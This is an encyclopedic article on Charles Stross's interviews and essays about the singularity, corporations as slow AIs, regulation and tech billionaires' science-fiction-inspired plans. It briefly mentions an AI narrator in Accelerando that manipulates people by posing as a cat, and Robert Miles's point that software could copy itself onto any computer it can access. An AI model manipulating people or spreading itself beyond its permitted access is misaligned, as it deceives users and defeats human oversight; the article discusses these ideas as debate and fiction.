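# Charles Stross's interviews on technology billionaires and AI hype

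## Who Charles Stross is and what he thought of the singularity before 2017

Charles Stross is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh. His best-known novel, *Accelerando* (2005), is about the singularity, a supposed moment when technological progress, usually driven by AI that improves itself, becomes too fast to predict or control. Since 2017 Stross has argued in talks, interviews and blog posts that some very rich people in the technology industry have mistaken stories like his for plans. He has also criticised AI hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence, and has compared corporations to a slow kind of AI.

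Stross worked as a programmer during the dot-com boom, wrote about software for computer magazines, and spent years in online circles that discussed the singularity long before most of the public had heard of it. By 2011 he had written that he did not expect it to happen.

### From pharmacy to *Accelerando*

Stross wanted to be a novelist from childhood, but people told him to get a proper job first, so he studied pharmacy and qualified in 1987. The work went badly, and he had trouble sleeping whenever he suspected he might have poisoned somebody, as he recalled in Jon Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a written interview on the online forum the WELL. In 1989 he went back to university for a one-year conversion degree in computer science. He then spent about four years as a technical writer before moving into web development and then a string of Scottish start-ups. He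 joined the last of these, Datacash, as its first programmer two weeks before the company formally existed.

In an extract from his memoirs in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009), Stross calls a French bank's e-commerce subsidiary the "uttermost bane" of his life in 1998 and 1999. Its programming interface turned out to contain some horrifying shortcuts. He left Datacash two months after its stock market flotation for a better offer from an internet provider that was also about to float. Then the bubble burst, the provider's backers vanished, and the new job disappeared before he could start it. Stross turned to journalism, chiefly a column about Linux in the magazine *Computer Shopper*, and moved into fiction over the next three years. He had therefore lived through one technology boom and its collapse before he began to write about later ones.

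*Accelerando* grew out of the same period. Nikola Danaylov's *Charlie Stross* (2011), the show notes to a podcast interview, traces its first story, "Lobsters", to his time as a start-up "code monkey". *Asimov's Science Fiction* published "Lobsters" in June 2001. Stross told the trade magazine Locus (*Charles Stross*, 2005) that halfway through the sequel he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies about three generations of one family. He spent five years on the nine stories, which became the novel after he changed about a tenth of the text. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* rates it the genre's fullest attempt to depict what a singularity would do to human life.

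### The ideas the novel uses

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful answers. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, set out the technological version in a 1993 paper. If people build a machine as intelligent as themselves, it can help design a better one, which can design a better one still, with each round taking less time than the last. At some point, people can no longer follow or forecast events. Vinge wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that science fiction writers noticed the problem early and "felt an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation now led to the unknowable within decades rather than millions of years.

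In *Accelerando* (2005), Stross charts the approach to the singularity by the solar system's computing power per gram of matter, an idea he took from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Early in the book, the babies born each day and the microchips made each day add equal amounts of processing power to the world, and within ten months the chips will add more. The critical threshold is one million instructions per second per gram. The singularity lies beyond that threshold, and the narrator defines it as "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless". By the fifth chapter, computing power has reached about a billion instructions per second per gram, and it can rise much further only if somebody starts taking the large planets apart. Mercury is the first to be dismantled, and its matter becomes a cloud of solar-powered computers.

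The other main device in *Accelerando* is mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, which so far is only an idea in reality. In Stross's description, a computer holds a map of the brain, feeds it signals that imitate the nerves, reads what comes out, and uses that to move a model body in a model world. Researchers in the book begin with spiny lobsters, one neuron at a time. Later, sixty-three uploaded people cross three light years in a starship the size of a drinks can. Because uploads in the novel are copies, most of the flesh-and-blood originals carry on with their lives at home.

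Many of these ideas were common among the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning movement and mailing list of the 1990s whose members discussed self-improving AI, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). *Accelerando* has all three, and some of its characters have themselves vitrified to wait for a better future. It also has living companies and "slyly self-aware financial instruments", an early sign of the comparison between corporations and AI that Stross began making in earnest in 2017.

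Readers have disagreed about whether the book is an advertisement. *There and Back Again*, an article in the study of religion, places it among novels that make transhumanist hopes look normal and so encourage belief in uploading and the singularity. On the forum LessWrong, the post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* presents the plot as an optimistic but coherent picture of a world with many competing AIs. Stross commented on the post, some two decades after the novel came out, that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than that. He pointed out that most of humanity is dead by chapter eight, and that the narrator is an AI that looks like a pet cat because people are easier to manipulate that way. The text mostly supports him, though an author's late comments on his own book deserve some suspicion. Its bulletin from the far side of the singularity announces that death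 is abolished, but it also describes two billion unmodified people scrambling in the wreckage, which a reader drawn to the first part can easily overlook.

### From fellow-traveller to sceptic

Stross already had reservations about the singularity in 2003. In that year's interview on Lebkowsky's forum, he called himself a "fellow-traveller" of the Extropians. He had no argument with their goals and principles, but he thought some of their proposed methods were dubious and did not accept all their ideas. His first published novel, *Singularity Sky*, had just come out, and one of the forum's readers had enjoyed it as a parody of the Extropians. Asked whether his futures were meant to be plausible, Stross said that this one was "not very", that *Accelerando* would be somewhat more rigorous because it started closer to the present, and that he knew he could not predict the future. He allowed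 that amplifying human intelligence might change everything, but said somebody would first have to find out what intelligence is.

Five years later he sounded more impatient. In a Guardian interview quoted in the blog post *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008), the singularity was "old hat" to him, and he complained that writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and were using it, together with nanotechnology, as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". The same year, in Locus' *Charles Stross* (2008), he listed AI and the singularity with faster-than-light travel as standard genre ideas that science fiction took too much for granted, though they were all "still speculative".

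Stross was harsher about space colonies in that conversation. He said they made no economic sense because they were phenomenally expensive and bought nothing useful, and that people who wanted them anyway had made them a religion. He thought their faith might almost be enough to get the colonies built, and pitied whoever went along. His later remarks about billionaires and Mars start from much the same view. His criticism did not come from a dislike of technology as such. In GamesRadar's *Exclusive Charles Stross talks Halting State*, also from 2008, he said that without medical technology he would be dead.

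Danaylov, who partly credits *Accelerando* with making him start his Singularity Weblog, published his podcast interview with Stross on 1 June 2011. The notes list brain uploading, the singularity and "our chances of surviving it" among the topics but do not include Stross's answers, which he wrote down himself three weeks later.

### "Three arguments against the singularity"

Stross wrote the blog essay *Three arguments against the singularity* to say what he really thought, because he kept getting email from readers of *Accelerando* who took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He wrote that he was not an Extropian, though he had taken part in their discussions since the early 1990s, and that he was certainly not a libertarian. He admitted at the outset that he could not prove that either a singularity or uploading was impossible, and that he was offering guesses about how likely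 they were.

Stross argued that Vinge's route to superhuman AI, which runs through human-equivalent AI, was unlikely to be followed. Human intelligence is a product of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive, so much of what comes with it is of no use to a machine or its buyers. Buyers want software that understands speech and takes hints, but not software that sleeps a third of the time, sulks, or has plans of its own. Stross, for example, did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination. He concluded that nobody would have much reason to build a human-equivalent mind, and that without one, superhuman AI would not arrive. Societies might also restrict the research on ethical grounds, as they restrict research on human embryos. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder, and breeding and discarding thousands of them to develop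 a working version might be genocide.

Stross also described a design that would avoid the problem, which he got from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his own novel *Rule 34*. Consciousness seems to involve a running model of oneself, and some people with brain damage attach that sense of self to an outside object. An AI might similarly attach its sense of self to the person it serves and regard that person's needs as its own. It could still harm its owner by accident, but it would have no motive to make itself into something grander.

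The weakness of this argument is that it rests on demand. Vinge's loop needs a machine that is good at designing machines, but that machine does not obviously need moods or a body clock, so the loop could still work even if nobody ever paid for those. One commenter under the essay objected that Stross had dealt only with AI on a human template and not with self-improving AI in general. The same person suspected that a program would find it very hard to make itself cleverer without breaking itself, which would have been a better argument for Stross's conclusion than the one he gave. Another commenter, signing as Simon, answered the point about demand by saying he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such a thing tomorrow if they could. Schroeder's design has a weakness too, because it assumes that engineers could place an AI's sense of self wherever they liked,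 and doing so may be most of the difficulty.

Stross was more open to mind uploading. He wrote that only someone who thinks mind and body are separate substances has grounds to call it impossible. His objections concerned the consequences. Working uploads would contradict the doctrine of an immortal soul, and he expected a religious conflict far more heated than the abortion debate. (Several commenters thought religions would simply adapt, as they have to modern medicine.) The uploads also might not thrive. Stross quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind in cyberspace to a person in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Every event would have to be translated into something a body could sense, an overhead that native programs would not have. Stross suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be reproducing the body and its surroundings, because people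 evolved among living things and would keep wanting either the real world or a perfect imitation of it.

His third target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that we may be living in a computer simulation run by a later civilisation. Stross doubted that anyone able to build one would bother with ancestors as primitive as us, but his main objection was that nobody inside could ever test the idea. He also meant it as a criticism that the idea offered an afterlife without a god and would make a good basis for a high-tech religion.

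Instead, he expected "increasingly solicitous machines" with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and no take-off, sudden or slow. He closed by saying that it was unwise to live as though these things would arrive in his lifetime, since they might never happen. This point does not depend on any of the three arguments being right, and it is the part of the essay closest to his later quarrel with people who invest on the assumption that these things will arrive.

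### Locus again, and the record since 2017

Stross kept writing about the singularity despite his doubts. At the time of Locus' *Charles Stross* (December 2011), he was finishing *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic post-singularity novel, with Cory Doctorow. He also spoke up for "Mundane SF", a school of writers who try to do without the genre's stock devices. He listed AI among these devices, along with time travel and alien contact, and said that all of them were more or less plausible but might turn out never to exist.

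The published extract from Locus' September 2016 interview, *Charles Stross*, is about the surveillance state and does not mention AI. Stross argued that the US National Security Agency had two conflicting jobs, spying on others and keeping the country's own systems secure, and had drifted towards the first because success there is easier to demonstrate. Nobody had to intend the resulting insecurity. He had said something similar to Locus in 2005, when he described a planetary government "running on autopilot" under trade rules and treaties, with nobody in control and nobody to complain to. Over these years, he worried less about computers pursuing the wrong goal than about institutions doing so.

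Stross's fullest statements since 2017 are in his own writing. His December 2017 talk is published in full as *Dude you broke the future* (2018), and his blog, *Charlie's Diary* (2026), was still active in January 2026, when he announced the last novel in his main *Laundry Files* series. Some of his best-known lines also circulate as short quotations, such as the passage on science fiction writers as entertainers that the programmer Simon Willison posted in November 2023. The interviews cover these subjects less evenly. Those with a published text include written exchanges with readers that are mainly about his novels, with only an answer or two on AI or billionaires. For podcasts that have only audio and show notes, the notes show which topics came up but not what he thinks about them.

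## 2017 and 2018: corporations compared to AI, and the case for regulation

In December 2010, Stross developed his worry about institutions that nobody controls into a theory of corporations, in a blog post called "Invaders from Mars". Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) reprinted a passage in which he described a global state that worked for the benefit of "non-human entities with non-human goals", by which he meant corporations. He wrote that they had the media reach to distract people from anything that threatened them and the money to fight public opposition in court. In his account, individuals could serve them and live very well as chief executives or politicians, or resist and be overwhelmed. He concluded that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

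Futurismic printed a counterpoint from the economist Paul Krugman, who blamed the financial crisis on greedy individuals rather than hive minds. He said they used companies to enrich themselves and often wrecked the companies. One reader compared a corporation to a car and said that if it hits a telephone pole, the driver should go to prison. Another thought both men were right, because the corporate form protects such people and discourages their colleagues from objecting. Stross's later view is compatible with this, since by 2017 he was saying that chief executives can train a corporation, up to a point, to serve their personal desires, although it can also get rid of them.

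By 2016, Stross was comparing corporations to AI instead of aliens. The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks* describes a public event in Washington where he suggested that joint stock companies might already mimic what an AI would do. He said that people are interchangeable inside them, that they do not seem to serve human needs, and that outsiders often cannot work out their motives. He was less worried that AI would enslave people than that somebody would use it "to take away our agency". His examples were software, which had taken over much of the research that new law graduates used to do, and self-driving trucks, which might take over drivers' work.

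### The argument in Leipzig

Stross set out the comparison in full in December 2017, in a talk called "Dude, you broke the future!" at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual meeting of hackers in Leipzig. To write a novel set ten years ahead, he said, he used to assume that 90% of that world already existed, that he could predict another 9% from things like chip makers' plans, and that he could not predict the last 1%. He now put the shares at 80%, 15% and 5%. He ruled out the singularity as the explanation, saying that engineers were building self-optimising tools that were no more like a human mind than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. He looked to history for a better model and chose the company.

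Stross counts corporations as artificial intelligences, and so dates the arrival of AI to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act let founders register a company for a fee instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament, and the law treated the company as a separate person. Stross read the hackers an eighteenth-century legal definition of a corporation, as many individuals united in one body that outlives them and can act in several respects as an individual, and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software. He argued that these "very old, very slow AIs" pursue goals and absorb one another, which is largely why the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. They also replace their staff much as a body replaces its cells, and increasingly use software in place of people.

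Stross then turned to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, regardless of what happens to the people who built it. Elon Musk feared such a machine, and Stross thought Musk should look at his own companies. He described Tesla as a battery maximizer, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. SpaceX maximized payloads in orbit, and SolarCity maximized solar panels. He argued that all three were ultimately designed to maximize shareholder returns, even if they overheated the planet in the process.

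Stross said that every company, whether it sells beer or life insurance, shares the implicit goal of revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over. In the version on his blog, Stross (2017) calls this by its technical term, "instrumental convergence". The term means that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because money, power and survival help with almost any goal.

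Stross is inconsistent about what corresponds to the paperclips. At different points it is batteries, revenue or shareholders' returns, and these can conflict, as when a firm raises revenue by selling at a loss. In the original thought experiment, paperclips are the final goal and everything else is a means to them. Revenue is a means in Stross's account, so strictly it corresponds to the steel and electricity that the machine collects. This barely weakens his argument, because people mostly fear what the machine would do to get those resources.

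Stross argued that companies usually earn revenue by making what they say they make, but sometimes change their surroundings so that money comes in regardless. His example was the car industry. Cars need filling stations, pipelines and access to other countries' oil. They also need jaywalking laws and low-density suburbs, which are bad for buses and trams, so car makers pay lobbyists and, where they can get away with it, bribes. Together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses, car companies form a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars, though no car company is a pure paperclip maximizer by itself. Nobody in the system has to want those deaths, and this is the feature of the paperclip story that matters most to his comparison.

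Stross called Musk's alarm about AI "mirror blind". In Stross's view, Musk had correctly described a dangerous kind of system but failed to notice that he ran several. Cory Doctorow went a little further in his Boing Boing report on the talk, writing that technology billionaires project their fears of their own businesses onto computers. Stross's claim is easier to defend because it requires only that Musk missed a resemblance and doesn't depend on why he fears AI.

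### How far the comparison holds

When an audience member asked whether he meant all this literally, Stross answered "almost literally" and brought up the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, and argued that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Stross said a corporation is a Chinese room with many people in it, and he saw little difference between people and software following the rules. He admitted that one has to look at a company "at a very abstract level" to see it this way.

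The abstraction leaves out that employees, unlike Searle's man, generally know what their company is doing and can argue, leak documents or resign. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that corporations' own people usually stop them from going too far and that large conspiracies tend to leak, while an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. On the forum MetaFilter, one reader of Stross's talk objected that a paperclip maximizer has an arbitrary goal and ignores all feedback, while a corporation has to adapt to customers, competitors and governments. Stross could reply that the car makers he discussed adapted by rewriting the rules, but they did not always win, as he acknowledged when he credited regulation for seat belts and crumple zones.

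In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (2018), Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how intelligent corporations are. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Miles accepted that corporations are more or less agents with general abilities, and that they beat any individual at tasks that divide well among specialists, such as designing a rocket. But he argued that this makes them broader than a person without making them much cleverer at any one thing. For tasks that do not divide, such as having a good idea, the best a company can do is collect suggestions and pick one. Miles simulated this with people whose ideas average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20. The best idea from a hundred people was about 25% better than one person's, and the best from a thousand was only about 35% better. (With that spread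 the gains should be nearer 50% and 65%, but they flatten out in the same way.) Real companies would gain less, because colleagues tend to think alike and a manager has to recognise the best idea. Miles's example was a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that helped win the game, but that a committee of Go players would have voted down because experts took it for a mistake.

Miles also said that a corporation can do a huge amount of work in a year but cannot react faster than the people in it, and usually reacts more slowly, so governments can sometimes keep up. Software might both do a huge amount of work and react quickly. It could also copy itself onto any computer it could access, whereas a company that wants a second engineering department has to hire one.

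These differences matter for a dispute that began a few weeks after the talk. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, had published a very similar comparison in BuzzFeed in December 2017, which Stross said he came across halfway through writing his talk. Chiang concluded that runaway capitalism was the real danger and that superintelligent AI was an imaginary threat that Silicon Valley had modelled on itself. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander liked the comparison. Facebook's employees know that users value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent AI might be in the same position. But he could not see how the resemblance showed that superintelligent AI would never exist, since stars resemble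 fusion power plants and that doesn't make fusion power impossible. He was also unconvinced by the charge of projection, because a determined critic can find such parallels anywhere, and because the worry about AI began with people like the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, well before technology billionaires took it up. Olle Häggström's *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018) argues more briefly that the existence of capitalism today does not mean that only capitalism is dangerous.

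Some readers of Slate Star Codex thought Alexander had missed Chiang's point, which was about capitalism rather than AI. Another commenter, in a separate thread, noted that Stross, unlike Chiang, uses the record of corporations to predict how AI in computers will behave. This is a fair reading. Stross doubts that humanlike, self-directed AI is coming, but for other reasons, chiefly that hardly anyone wants it. Applying the comparison to software makes him more worried, because he thinks the law copes badly with slow AIs (corporations) and will cope worse with fast ones.

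Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made a better case for taking comfort from corporations. Grace took the standard argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, replaced "AI" with "corporation", and found that most of it still made sense. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to end the world. If that is because they consist of people, or are not clever or coherent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI should state those conditions and show that they will not hold for AI.

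*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Grace picked the wrong test, because the most powerful organisations are likely to pose the largest risks and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, hold that her objections either already have answers or disappear when the argument is slightly reworded. Grace seems right that the argument should name its conditions, but the conditions she lists are the ones Miles and the forum commenter had in mind, and it is easy to imagine software that meets none of them. The comparison is therefore a poor reason to dismiss AI risk. It shows that an organised system can have all the information it needs about what people want and still do something else, and corporations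 stay in check mostly because they are slow and full of people.

### Advertising, fakes and addictive apps

Stross spent the second half of his talk on computers. He thought the web had gone wrong in 1995, when its builders decided to pay for it with advertising. Processing payments of a fraction of a cent per page over a modem looked too expensive, so websites showed banners instead. But people have only 168 hours of attention a week, and advertising dog biscuits to a cat owner doesn't work. Advertisers therefore had to learn who each person was and what held their attention, and fear and anger hold it at least as well as pleasure does. A social network that selects posts for attention will therefore show people things that upset them, even if nobody intended it to.

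Doctorow disagreed about the cause. In Boing Boing he blamed financial deregulation, which had made growth the highest corporate virtue, and argued that companies living on small payments would have poisoned the web in pursuit of them. Stross replied that this was entirely right but "a bit of a chicken-and-egg argument", since the commercial web needed a deregulated financial system to exist. Doctorow's version fits the slow AI theory better than Stross's does. If companies pursue revenue by any available means, advertising is only one of them. Zynga, a games company Stross cited as an example of addictive products, earned most of its money by selling virtual goods to players.

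Stross went on to describe four technologies that he expected to do more damage than the old slow AIs:

- **Targeted propaganda.** Campaigns could use people's social media activity to find persuadable voters and play on their particular fears. His example was the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. When a reader of Stross's blog asked whether that firm's methods really worked, he said it hardly mattered, because "the real thing will be along soon enough".
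- **Faked video and speech.** Neural networks could already put a film star's face on another body and imitate a voice. He gave it less than a decade before almost anyone could do this, and it took only a few years.
- **Addictive apps.** Developers could use machine learning to find what keeps each user coming back. A phone that recognises its owner's face could also watch the owner's expressions and adjust what it shows.
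- **Mob violence by app.** A game could combine people's locations with their religion, politics or sexuality, train its players to work in teams, and then start rewarding them for attacks.

The last of these is the weakest part of the talk. Stross said that the developer need not be an extremist, only a paperclip maximizer doing its usual work. A reader of the blog asked what company would want its users to attack people. Stross conceded that today's companies have no interest in massacring their customers, but added that some do sell tools for killing foreigners, and that three programmers might one day write such an app in a weekend. Both points may be true, but the second concerns small groups with bad intentions and easily built tools, which is a different problem from a large organisation blindly pursuing a goal.

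### Regulation: complaints and proposals

Stross saw regulators as the main defence against paperclip maximizers and thought they failed in two ways. One is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who ran the US Federal Communications Commission when it voted to drop its net neutrality rules. He thought capture could happen without a plot, because only people who understand a complicated industry can regulate it, and most of them have worked in it.

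The other failure is that regulation comes too late. European rules requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in 1993 or 1996, he said, but they arrived in 2011, when companies had other ways of tracking people. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had observed that the web went through five years of change in every calendar year. On that scale, the rules came 75 to 90 years late. Uber had existed for eight years and spread around the world by the time Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service.

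Stross's proposals were much less developed than his criticisms. He wrote that he had no solution to these regulatory problems and that the essay was a polemic to start a discussion. He did say that social media companies must learn to identify and flag targeted propaganda. In answer to questions, he called for "some form of effective oversight of Facebook", especially of how it writes the algorithms that choose what people see, and hoped that activists would persuade programmers to follow a simple moral rule such as "do no harm". He cited government bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants as precedents for restricting a harmful technology. He did not say who should oversee Facebook or with what powers. Any overseer would need experts on recommendation algorithms, most of whom work for companies like Facebook, which could give the industry the influence over regulators that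 Stross had just described.

Stross made his most concrete proposal in an interview at the same congress, The Parallax's *This is not the future sci-fi writer Charlie Stross predicted*. He wanted phones and cameras to sign their pictures cryptographically. The device would compute a code from the image and a secret key, and anyone could then check that nobody had altered the picture or the record of when and where it was taken. Stross thought the news media would find this essential within a decade, but he expected nothing to happen until a court had convicted somebody of murder or a similar crime on fake footage. A signature would help to authenticate an honest photograph, but it would not expose a staged scene or help anyone judge the many unsigned pictures in circulation.

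### "Fantasies" and the size of a colony

The Parallax also asked Stross about technological moonshots and elitism. He called space colonisation and AI "fantasies that allow the elite to escape engagement with the problems" that everyone else has to deal with. By AI he probably meant the godlike machines of the singularity, since he thought the software in his talk was real and dangerous. He said that two of Musk's aims, getting transport off fossil fuels and making launches cheap, were "very good goals", and that he questioned only Musk's long-term reason for pursuing them, which was to retire to Mars.

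Stross's case against a Mars colony as insurance for civilisation rests on a rough estimate of how many people it would need. If Earth were gone, the colony would have to make everything itself, raise its own children, look after its pensioners and train the people who train its specialists. He guessed that this would take between 7 million and 70 million people. He told The Parallax that about a third of a million people worked on the Apollo moon programme, which did not set up a colony, and that the total came to 30 or 40 million if he included those who fed, clothed and taught them.

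If a third of a million Apollo workers needed 30 or 40 million people in total, each worker depended on roughly a hundred others. That total is roughly 15% to 20% of the US population at the time and falls inside Stross's range for a colony, though he did not derive the range from it. The Apollo figure could be too high, because the farmers and teachers he counted also fed and taught millions of people who had nothing to do with Apollo, or too low, because the programme could buy whatever it needed from the rest of the world's economy. Stross estimated that perhaps a billion people keep today's technology going and advancing, so he was already assuming that a colony could manage with between 0.7% and 7% of that number.

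The estimate also assumes that the colony would need something close to present technology and about as much human labour to run it. The first assumption is reasonable on Mars, where a settlement could not fall back on simple farming if its machines failed. The second is less secure, because a colony with very capable machines might need far fewer than 7 million people, and Stross had told his Washington audience in 2016 that software was already replacing skilled workers. The figure is a minimum for a colony surviving alone, so it does not apply to one that can still order spare parts from Earth.

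He also made an argument that does not depend on the number. He told The Parallax that even after an ecological collapse had made Earth uninhabitable, domed cities would still be easier to build there than on Mars, because the builders would have "all the scrap lying around".

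## 2018 to 2025: technology billionaires and the science fiction they read

In 2017, Stross dismissed space colonies and AI as fantasies that let an elite avoid everyone else's problems. By 2023 he was arguing more specifically that rich technologists got these fantasies from the science fiction of their youth and were using it as a plan. He had made part of this argument earlier. The Space Review mentions a 2010 blog post in which he attacked libertarian space enthusiasts, and quotes his suggestion that people try colonising the Gobi Desert first. He blamed his own profession more in 2023 than he had before.

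### Two podcasts from 2020

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, hosted Stross on his podcast on 22 September 2020. The show notes from Behind the Tech (2020) call Stross one of Scott's favourite authors and describe a conversation ranging "from Trotskyism to bioscience research". They open with the question of whether science fiction inspired the listener to go into science or engineering. Scott grew up in a small town in rural Virginia, where science fiction was a favourite of his at the public library, according to the Computer History Museum.

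His colleague Harry Shum, who ran research at Microsoft, made a broader claim in the foreword to the company's science fiction anthology. Microsoft's *future visions anthology brings together science fiction and science fact* quotes him as saying that science and science fiction had together spurred on his generation of engineers, who were now "realizing much of what we dreamed of as kids". Stross later apologised for this influence, which Shum had described with pride.

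In the other podcast, The Skiffy and Fanty Show's *Charles Stross (a.k.a. Lord Case Nightmare Octarine)*, Paul Weimer interviewed Stross about *Dead Lies Dreaming*, a 2020 novel in the *Laundry Files* series. The notes list "wicked billionaires" among the attractions, along with curses, mansions and Donald Trump. Stross was therefore already writing rich men as villains, but neither podcast's notes mention what such men read.

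### The apology in Stuttgart

Stross made the full argument in November 2023, in a conference talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke that the writer and game designer Alex Blechman posted in 2021. In the joke, a science fiction author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

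*We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes the opening, where Stross offers "a heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs and then promises to examine science fiction's role in "providing justifications for the craziness". This is a weaker charge than saying science fiction caused the craziness, and it is easier to support.

The talk came days after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk on stage. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), Stross said that the summit's "whole panicky agenda" seemed to come from stories by popular entertainers like himself. He thought very rich people were using "shadow puppets", half remembered from their teenage reading, to get still more money out of investors,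 and were inadvertently steering government policy on privacy, face recognition and language models in the process. He also complained that they were spending medical resources on their own immortality when the world could have used a vaccine against every variant of COVID-19.

Stross's two accusations do not fit together well, because somebody who uses a story to impress investors knows that it is a story and has not mistaken it for a plan. Both kinds of billionaire may exist, but Stross does not say which is which. The origin of the summit's agenda also has little bearing on whether the fears raised there were justified, since a real danger can appear in a novel first.

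### Who wrote the plans

At the end of 2023, Stross turned the talk into a shorter essay for Scientific American, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*. It links each billionaire to specific ideas. Musk wants to colonise Mars, while Jeff Bezos prefers giant orbital habitats based on plans from the 1970s. Peter Thiel funds research into AI, life extension and "seasteading", which means building independent settlements at sea. Mark Zuckerberg had spent $10 billion on the Metaverse, a shared virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. The investor Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that, in Stross's summary, calls for unregulated capitalism and technological chaos.

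Stross traces the politics of these ideas back to Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926. Gernsback's kind of story combined the American dream of getting rich with frontier colonialism and a faith that technology can solve any problem. Stross likens it to Italian futurism, an art movement that celebrated speed, machines and violence, and says both were open to far-right thought. Gernsback's rival John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971 and promoted Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Stross calls Campbell a racist, a sexist and a red-baiter. He also includes in this history the novelist Ayn Rand, who thought unrestricted capitalism was the only acceptable social system.

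Campbell died in 1971, the year Musk was born, but Stross argues that Campbell's prejudices could still have reached Musk because science fiction writers recycle one another's work. Readers learn from old books what to expect, and writers who need to earn a living supply more of it. Stross compares the genre to a large language model trained on text full of the output of earlier models. Most science fiction is therefore conservative with a small "c", even when the author has no political purpose.

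This is also why Stross says that novelists are entertainers, not forecasters. They are trying to amuse an audience, he writes, and "any foresight is strictly coincidental". In Stuttgart he said that writers like the Torment Nexus because it makes a cool setting for a noir detective story. He was still making the point in 2024. The notes to The Futurists' podcast interview *Life Imitating Sci-Fi* (2024) describe science fiction authors as highbrow entertainers rather than gifted seers, but add that they tend to be fairly good at forecasting. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he said that all science fiction reflects its author's view of the reality they live in. If so, anyone who models the future on a 1970s novel is relying on its author's view of the 1970s.

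Linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna, who host the AI-critical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, discussed the essay with the writer Reo Eveleth in the episode *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025). They share most of Stross's dislikes, but Eveleth thought it "a little bit too easy" for a novelist to say that he only entertains. Ursula Le Guin and Octavia Butler plainly had things to say about people and power. Bender added that writers can say something without predicting the future. Eveleth and Hanna also suspected that much of the conservatism Stross attributes to the genre comes from publishers, who dislike taking risks on unknown writers.

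Their objection exposes a tension in the essay. A cautionary tale has a message, and an author who was only trying to earn a living has less reason to complain that somebody missed it. Stross could say that some books are warnings and others are just fun, and that billionaires have misused both. His closing lines mention "cautionary tales and entertainments" together, but the Torment Nexus joke is only about cautionary tales.

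### TESCREAL

Stross called the billionaires' outlook TESCREAL, a term he took from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and the Extropians were their libertarian wing in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring about the singularity. Cosmists look forward to our descendants spreading through the universe and remaking it. Rationalists here are members of the community around the forum LessWrong, who try to reason more clearly and worry a good deal about AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future because so many people may live in it.

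Gebru and Torres had used the acronym in public for some time before they argued, in a 2024 paper, that this "bundle" of ideologies was helping to drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They traced the bundle's roots to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Stross adds science fiction as a source. In a passage from the Stuttgart talk quoted in *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we’re living*, he said the ideology came from "an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past".

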